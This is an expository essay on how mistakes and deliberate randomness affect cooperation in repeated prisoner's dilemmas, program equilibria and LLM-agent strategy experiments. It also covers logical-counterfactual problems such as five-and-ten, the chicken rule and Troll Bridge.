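In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect, with or without trembles. Players who meet repeatedly can do better by making their cooperation depend on what the other did before.

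The best-known such strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes get 3 each in every round. If one defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting and average 2 each per round. Only another mistake can end this pattern, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation.

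If each player errs independently with probability e, the expected payoff in round n is 2 + (1 − 2e)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is 2.98 in the first round and about 2.13 in round 100. For a fixed number of rounds, the payoff approaches 3, the payoff without mistakes, as e shrinks to zero. But for any fixed small e, the payoff falls towards 2, the expected payoff from choosing at random, as the game goes on.

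Two players using tit for tat are also not in a subgame perfect equilibrium, as *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out. This problem doesn't depend on how often players err. Let w be the weight that a player gives to each round relative to the one before. After the other player slips, tit for tat requires retaliation, which leads to payoffs of 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, worth 4/(1 − w²) in total. Overlooking the slip brings 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − w). Retaliating is worthwhile only if w is at most ⅓. A player deciding whether to defect first chooses between the same two streams of payoffs, so tit for tat deters defection only if w is at least ⅓. Both conditions hold only when w is exactly ⅓. At any higher w, players have reason to cooperate, but they do better by overlooking a slip than by retaliating.

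Win-stay, lose-shift recovers much better. A player repeats their last action after getting 3 or 4 and switches after getting 0 or 1. If one of two cooperating players defects by mistake, that player gets 4 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. Each mistake lowers the pair's combined payoff by 6. If each player errs with a small probability e in each round, each averages about 3 − 6e per round, or 2.94 when e is 1 percent.

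The single round of mutual defection also deters deliberate cheating. A player who cheats gains 1 in one round and loses 2 in the next, so cheating brings no net gain if the next round's weight is at least ½. This depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, the player would gain 2 and then lose 2, and cheating would bring a net gain at any weight below 1.

In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) study populations of patient players who rarely make mistakes, where strategies spread if they earn more than average. They prove that win-stay, lose-shift can repel invasions up to a certain size by any mixture of other strategies. Neither always defecting nor "grim", which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, can do this. A single mistake permanently ends cooperation between two grim players. Dal Bó and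 Pujals acknowledge that experiments on repeated games have found little support for win-stay, lose-shift.

### How mistakes can stabilize cooperation

When everyone cooperates, a player who would punish defection earns exactly as much as one who would tolerate it. Mistakes can help cooperation by making their payoffs differ. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) models groups whose members decide each round whether to contribute to a common fund. The strictest cooperators stop contributing as soon as anyone else doesn't contribute, while more tolerant ones accept some defections.

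Without mistakes, tolerant players can gradually become common among strict ones, until defectors can profit from them. When someone fails to contribute by mistake, strict players stop contributing, but a tolerant player in their group contributes alone for a round and earns less than they do. This keeps tolerant players from becoming common. Choi and Huhh show that mistakes can make the tolerant strategies stable too, if the game is likely enough to continue after each round.

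This stability comes with much shorter cooperation when players make mistakes. If the game has a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round, a group that never errs cooperates for 100 rounds on average. Ten strict cooperators who each err 1 percent of the time cooperate for only about 10 rounds. The model also assumes that defectors never contribute by mistake.

Mistakes can either sustain or undermine cooperation when players meet a new partner each time and see only a few of that partner's past actions. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, adapt Selten's definition to this case. They replace each player's trembles with a small share of agents who follow fixed strategies, and let that share shrink to zero. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, the only perfect equilibrium in their main model is for everyone to defect. In that case,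 players gain least from defecting against habitual defectors, so those are the partners they are most willing to cooperate with.

If defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation can be a perfect equilibrium as long as players see at least two of their partner's past actions. Players cooperate if they see no defections, sometimes defect if they see one, and always defect if they see two or more. With the payoffs used here, defecting gains 1 against either, which is exactly on the boundary between ruling out cooperation and allowing it. Raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator to 5 would rule it out, while lowering the payoff for cooperating with a defector to −1 would allow it.

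### Programs that read each other's code

AI agents may be able to cooperate even in a single round if they can read each other's source code. In the version that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, two people each submit a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing an action. It is an equilibrium for both people to submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. If one person submits a different program, the other person's program defects, and the person who switched gets a payoff of at most 1.

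This equilibrium can fail even if neither program slips during play. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld notes that an extra space in one program would make both defect. He says researchers want equilibria that are robust to such details, but that this robustness is an intuitive idea, not a formal solution concept like trembling-hand equilibrium.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. When two of these programs play each other, the random step keeps them from simulating each other forever. Each simulation has a probability ε of being the last, so the chain has 1/ε levels on average, or 100 if ε is 1 percent. The last level cooperates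 and every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate.

Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates with probability ε. The program earns 4 when FairBot cooperates and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε, or 1.03 if ε is 1 percent. If a program cooperates with probability p, FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the program earns 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p on average. As long as ε is below ⅔, this average rises with p, so the best reply to FairBot is to cooperate every time and earn 3. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium, and differences in the opponent's code don't matter if its behaviour is the same.

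Unlike Selten's trembles, this ε is chosen deliberately by the programmer and always leads to cooperation. It doesn't protect the programs from real errors. Oesterheld compares FairBot to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies. Both can therefore copy mistakes. If every run of a program, real or simulated, returns the wrong action 1 percent of the time and ε is also 1 percent, two FairBots cooperate only about 66 percent of the time, because an error in one simulation is copied by the levels above it. Raising ε to 10 percent shortens the chain of simulations and raises cooperation to about 92 percent, but a program that always defects then earns 1.3. If errors affect only the final action and not the simulations, the programs cooperate 99 percent of the time with either value of ε.

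In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer find programs of this kind relatively robust, but note that the original design doesn't work for games in general. With three players, for example, a program that simulates both of the others starts two new simulations at each level, so the process is certain to end only if ε is at least ½.

### Agents that see only how similar they are

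Developers may not want to reveal an agent's full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each agent receives only a number that indicates how different the two agents are. Each player chooses a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the number is at or below it. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent.

Suppose the noise is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, neither agent ever receives a number above 1, so both always cooperate. A player who lowers their threshold by a small amount d also widens the gap by d. Their agent then defects with probability 2d, and the other agent defects with probability d. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the player gains 2d from defecting and loses 3d from the other agent's defections, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. The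 same is true for a wider range of noise if the players raise their thresholds to match.

Full cooperation is impossible if the noise has no upper limit, because some noise will be large enough to make an agent defect against an exact copy, whatever the threshold. A very high threshold makes this rare, but it also makes cheating profitable. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both players choose a threshold of 3. Their agents cooperate 99.9 percent of the time and earn almost 3 each. If one player lowers their threshold to 1, their agent defects 84 percent of the time. The other agent still cooperates 84 percent of the time, because the gap of 2 between their thresholds is hard to tell from noise, and the cheat earns about 3.37.

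The same researchers tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in a more complex version of the game. When two networks started from random settings and took turns learning to respond to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection. In other runs, each network was first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of 28 such pairs, 26 then settled on partial cooperation. Full cooperation was worth −1 and mutual defection −5, and the 28 pairs averaged about −2.77.

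### Experiments with language models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets a payoff of 5. For each of three styles of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o turned into code. In some matches, each player's action had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

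With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points a round against each other without errors and 2.62 with them. Claude's fell from 2.99 to 2.07, which is less than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players would average with the same errors. Errors lowered the average for Claude's strategies less, from 2.64 to 2.51, when the prompt described a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation, and avoided the language of game theory.

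The researchers also simulated evolution in populations of 12 players, with four of each attitude. At each step, a copy of one player, chosen with probability proportional to its earnings, replaced a random player, until only one attitude was left. When Claude criticized and rewrote its own strategies, aggressive players took over in 16 percent of runs without errors and 37 percent of runs with errors. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors mask aggression, because a player who sees a defection can't tell whether it was deliberate.

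A simpler explanation may be that errors left cooperation with almost no advantage. With errors, these cooperative strategies earned 2.05 against each other, and aggressive strategies earned 2.02 against them. By chance alone, each attitude would take over in a third of the runs.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs for each condition. Errors made aggressive takeovers more common for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The share of runs that ended in cooperation fell by an average of about 6 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. But aggressive players took over in more than a third of runs for only three combinations, so errors mostly removed the advantage of cooperating without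 making aggression the better strategy.

A population that starts out mostly aggressive has more trouble recovering when there are errors. With eight aggressive players out of 12, aggression took over in 12 to 65 percent of runs without errors and 52 to 77 percent of runs with errors, depending on the model and prompt. By chance alone, it would take over in 67 percent.

Newer models may cope better with errors, but the evidence is weak. Cooperative outcomes fell by an average of 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Both studies used a single error rate, so they can't show how high the rate could go before cooperation broke down. Because the simulation added the errors, the results don't measure how often language-model agents make mistakes of their own.

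## Forced exploration and the chicken rule in logical counterfactuals

A program that can read another agent's code may also read its own and work out what it will do. It then has trouble judging the actions it won't take, because this requires logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if an agent took an action that its own source code rules out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists reasoning about such claims among the open problems of decision theory. Some proposed remedies resemble Selten's trembles, because they make the agent take, or threaten to take, actions it would otherwise never take.

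### The five-and-ten problem

In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and that of its environment, which gives the agent whichever bill it takes. Taking the $10 is obviously better, but two common ways of comparing the actions can fail.

One way for an agent to choose an action is to calculate the expected payoff given each action. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, and the formula gives 0/0 for every possible result of taking the $10. The expression 0/0 also came up in Ganzfried's tree, at a point the player reaches only by mistake.

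The other is to prove what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches long enough always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof should exist.

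The explanation depends on two facts about logic. First, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false, so a statement with a false condition is true whatever it concludes. Second, Löb's theorem (1955) says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In this case, P is the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

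1. Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds a proof and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The environment pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false condition and is also true.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable, and the proof system can establish this by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

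Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a false conclusion that an action is bad, reached only because the agent will not take it. The reasoning is circular but valid, and the agent doesn't correct it by thinking for longer.

This agent takes the $10 only by default, but a spurious proof can also mislead an agent that chooses by comparing payoffs. Suppose an agent looks for any proofs about payoffs, shortest first, and takes the action with the higher payoff. It would take the $10 here, because the correct proofs are very short. But if the environment's code is complicated, the correct proofs get longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

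A real agent can never be sure its hardware will work, but this uncertainty doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but the damage would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out badly, and it keeps going left for that reason alone. Selten's model avoids this problem by assuming that lapses are independent, so a player who slips once is no more likely to slip at the next decision.

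### A threat against oneself

Vladimir Slepnev published a precise model of a proof-searching agent in 2011, with a patch by Vladimir Nesov that became known as the chicken rule. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains the rule. Before looking for proofs about payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

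An agent never has to act on the chicken rule if its proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. If the agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, the rule would make it take the $10, and the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do.

This also rules out the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $0. By examining the environment, the agent can prove that taking the $10 pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays $0, it could combine the two results to prove that it doesn't take the $10, and the rule makes that proof impossible.

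Benson-Tilsen then asked whether a different search order could work as well. The agents in this model have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any statement is provable. For each action, an agent checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order that it knows and records the first one that the action provably leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. If the agent provably won't take an action, "if I take it, I get x" is provable for every x, so the agent records whichever payoff comes first in that action's order.

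Suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. If the agent provably didn't take the $10, it would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and so it would take the $5. By Löb's theorem, the agent then provably doesn't take the $10, and it gets $5 less than it could have because of how its lists begin.

Suppose both lists start with infinity. If the agent provably wouldn't take some action, it would record infinity for that action and then have to take an action it provably wouldn't take. This can't happen if the proof system is sound, so every recorded payoff is correct and the agent takes the $10.

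Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only kind of search order that guarantees the best action when the agent knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs. Every list must start with infinity or the highest possible payoff. With any other order, in some cases the agent never takes the best action, however high its payoff. Since starting with the highest payoff has the same effect as Nesov's rule, Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only way to win.

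One reply in online discussion of the problem is that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule. This is compatible with the theorem, because Benson-Tilsen's agents have no separate chicken rule either, and their search order has the same effect. The theorem covers only this class of agents, so it does not show that every good reasoner must play chicken.

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the rule because the agent appears to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

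### Learning from random actions

An agent that faces similar decisions many times can estimate payoffs from experience instead of proving them. But it gets no experience of actions it never takes, so nothing corrects a false belief about them.

A logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, shows how such a belief can last. It works like a betting market. Suppose the trader with most of the money bets that taking the $10 would pay almost nothing. The market cancels this bet unless the agent takes the $10. The agent relies on the market's odds and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time. The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, so it is not enough for the agent to assign a positive probability to taking it.

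Epsilon-exploration makes the agent take each action at random with a small fixed probability, epsilon, so that it learns what follows from each one. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns to take the $10 except when it explores. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat exploration as a special case and ignore the results the rest of the time.

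In the post *Troll Bridge*, Demski connects the chicken rule to random exploration through four rules, each a small change from the one before:

- If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes it.
- If the agent gives an action probability zero, it takes it.
- If the agent gives an action a probability below epsilon, it takes it.
- The agent takes each action at random with probability epsilon.

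The first two rules are equivalent if the agent gives probability zero to exactly the statements it can disprove. The third extends the second to very unlikely actions, because the agent has little experience of them and its estimates may be poor. The fourth replaces the agent's uncertainty with an outside source of randomness.

Under the last two rules, unlike the first two, the agent actually takes bad actions. An agent that takes a disastrous action with probability 0.1 percent at each decision has a 63 percent chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 decisions.

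### When a random action is a bad guide

Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unexpectedly, and the result may differ when the agent takes that action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants a guard who would never steal. The interviewer may fail to predict a rare random theft, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable when the agent explores. But an agent that learned from this to steal regularly would not get the job.

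A variant of the five-and-ten problem puts numbers on the error. Let A be the amount the agent takes, and let P(A = 5) be the probability that its own beliefs give to taking the $5. Its payoff is

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000.

The division only keeps the payoff between 0 and 1, so we can leave it out. An agent that takes the $5 99 percent of the time, and expects to, averages about 104. An agent that takes the $10 99 percent of the time averages about 11.

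The exploring agent ends up with 11. It can't predict when it will explore, so P(A = 5) is the same whichever bill it takes on a given occasion. The $10 therefore pays 5 more in every comparison. The agent learns to take it and loses most of the much larger reward for being predictable.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. If both start by cooperating, a random defection earns the agent 4 instead of 3, because the opponent didn't foresee it. The agent learns to defect more often, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with 1.

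### Troll Bridge

These failures come from what the agent learns by exploring, but Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule leads to a false verdict without any exploration. *Troll Bridge* presents the problem as a story in which an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

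In the version for agents that rely on proofs, the dumb reason for crossing is that the agent's proof system is inconsistent, meaning it can prove a contradiction. The agent can't prove that its own system is consistent, so its failure to cross is understandable. Strangely, though, it proves that crossing would blow up the bridge, as if crossing could make its logic inconsistent.

An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better, because it can accept a small risk. Suppose it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays if it assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. The first instruction is a form of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of it. The agent is certain of anything it can prove.

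Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays.

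The size of the loss hardly matters to this argument. If the explosion reduced the agent's utility by only 0.000001, the agent would still refuse to cross. Yet crossing would be worthwhile even with a 99.9999 percent chance of an explosion, because a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 10 is worth 0.00001. If the agent's logic is consistent, there is no danger, because the chicken rule never makes it cross.

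Small changes to the agent don't solve the problem. If the agent breaks ties by crossing, a troll that also punishes ties produces the same result. The problem also arises for an agent that doesn't know every logical truth, as long as it eventually finds this argument and accepts it. A logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

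The version with exploration requires a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. These explosions also make it hard for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards without logical reasoning, to discover that crossing can be safe. But if such an agent starts out optimistic enough about crossing, it crosses every time and never learns to avoid the bridge. Agents that reason logically refuse to cross regardless of their initial expectations.

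One commenter on the post thought the reasoning was sane, since an agent that relies on proof could cross only by proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player considering an unusual move should first work out what it leads to, rather than assume that making it would be a sign of insanity and that all their later moves would therefore be terrible. I find this reply persuasive for the probabilistic agent, which gives up 10 to avoid a loss it has no independent reason to expect.

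Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent, which are much more common than problems like this one. *Troll Bridge* therefore leaves open whether agents need a full account of logical counterfactuals or the problem is too hard. *Musings on Exploration* leans towards thinking it is too hard. The troll punishes the ability to run randomized experiments, so there is little reason to expect an agent that depends on them to do well.

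In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) looks for agents that cross while still accepting everything they can prove. One easy way is to separate an agent's judgments about what its actions would cause from its ordinary conditional probabilities. A proof that crossing yields −10 then no longer determines what the agent expects from crossing. It is harder to say where those separate judgments should come from.

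### Comparison with Selten's trembles

The chicken rule and epsilon-exploration both give meaning to actions that an agent would otherwise never take, as trembles do, but they work differently.

| | Selten's trembles | Chicken rule | Epsilon-exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who introduces the randomness? | The theorist, as an assumption about every player | Nobody; the programmer adds a fixed rule | The programmer, as in ε-grounded FairBot |
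| Does it vanish? | Yes, in the limit | There is none to remove | No, epsilon stays fixed |
| Does the agent take the unwanted action? | Only in the perturbed games | Never, if its logic is sound | Yes, occasionally |
| Can others predict it? | They know the probabilities but not when a slip will occur | A stronger reasoner can predict the agent's choice, but the agent can't prove it in advance | Only if they can foresee the random choice |

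Unlike forced exploration, the chicken rule works through a threat that the agent never carries out. Selten wanted to discard equilibria that rest on such threats, like the incumbent's price war. The incumbent would not start that war if the other firm entered, but the agent's code would carry out its threat if it found the proof.

Trembles also solve an easier problem than the five-and-ten problem, because a game tree states the payoff of every action, including those that nobody takes. Trembles only have to determine how much weight each point in the tree receives, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem has to work out the payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the right answer looks easy from outside because whoever sets up the problem has already separated the agent from its environment, a view the agent does not have of itself.

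Researchers disagree about whether good decisions should need any of these devices. In one proposed test for theories of counterfactuals, an agent predicts the payoff of each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but sometimes explores, and it may receive information that reveals when it will explore. If it ignores this information, it can calculate the payoffs but may miss something useful, whereas using the information gives some actions probability zero again.

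A commenter objected that exploration is a hack and that a "trembling hand shouldn't be required for good decisions". The commenter argued that an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and that a good theory should need no other uncertainty. Someone else pointed out that exploration is standard when a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. The reply was that the gambler explores to gain information for later rounds, whereas the agent here explores to make a single decision well defined.

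Nisan, who proposed the test, agreed in a reply collected in *All of Nisan's Comments + Replies* that exploration is a hack. But Nisan considered the source of an agent's uncertainty a separate question from how the agent should reason about counterfactuals, and was content to rely on exploration for now.

In another exchange with Nisan, Vanessa Kosoy describes agents that learn which predictors their environment contains. Such an agent acts as if it would receive a high reward whenever a predictor was wrong, and then chooses the policy with the best worst case. In the variant with the bonus of 100, suppose a reliable predictor replaces the agent's own beliefs. The worst case is then that the prediction is right, which pays 105 for taking the $5 and 10 for taking the $10. The agent takes the $5 and receives the bonus that the exploring agent loses.
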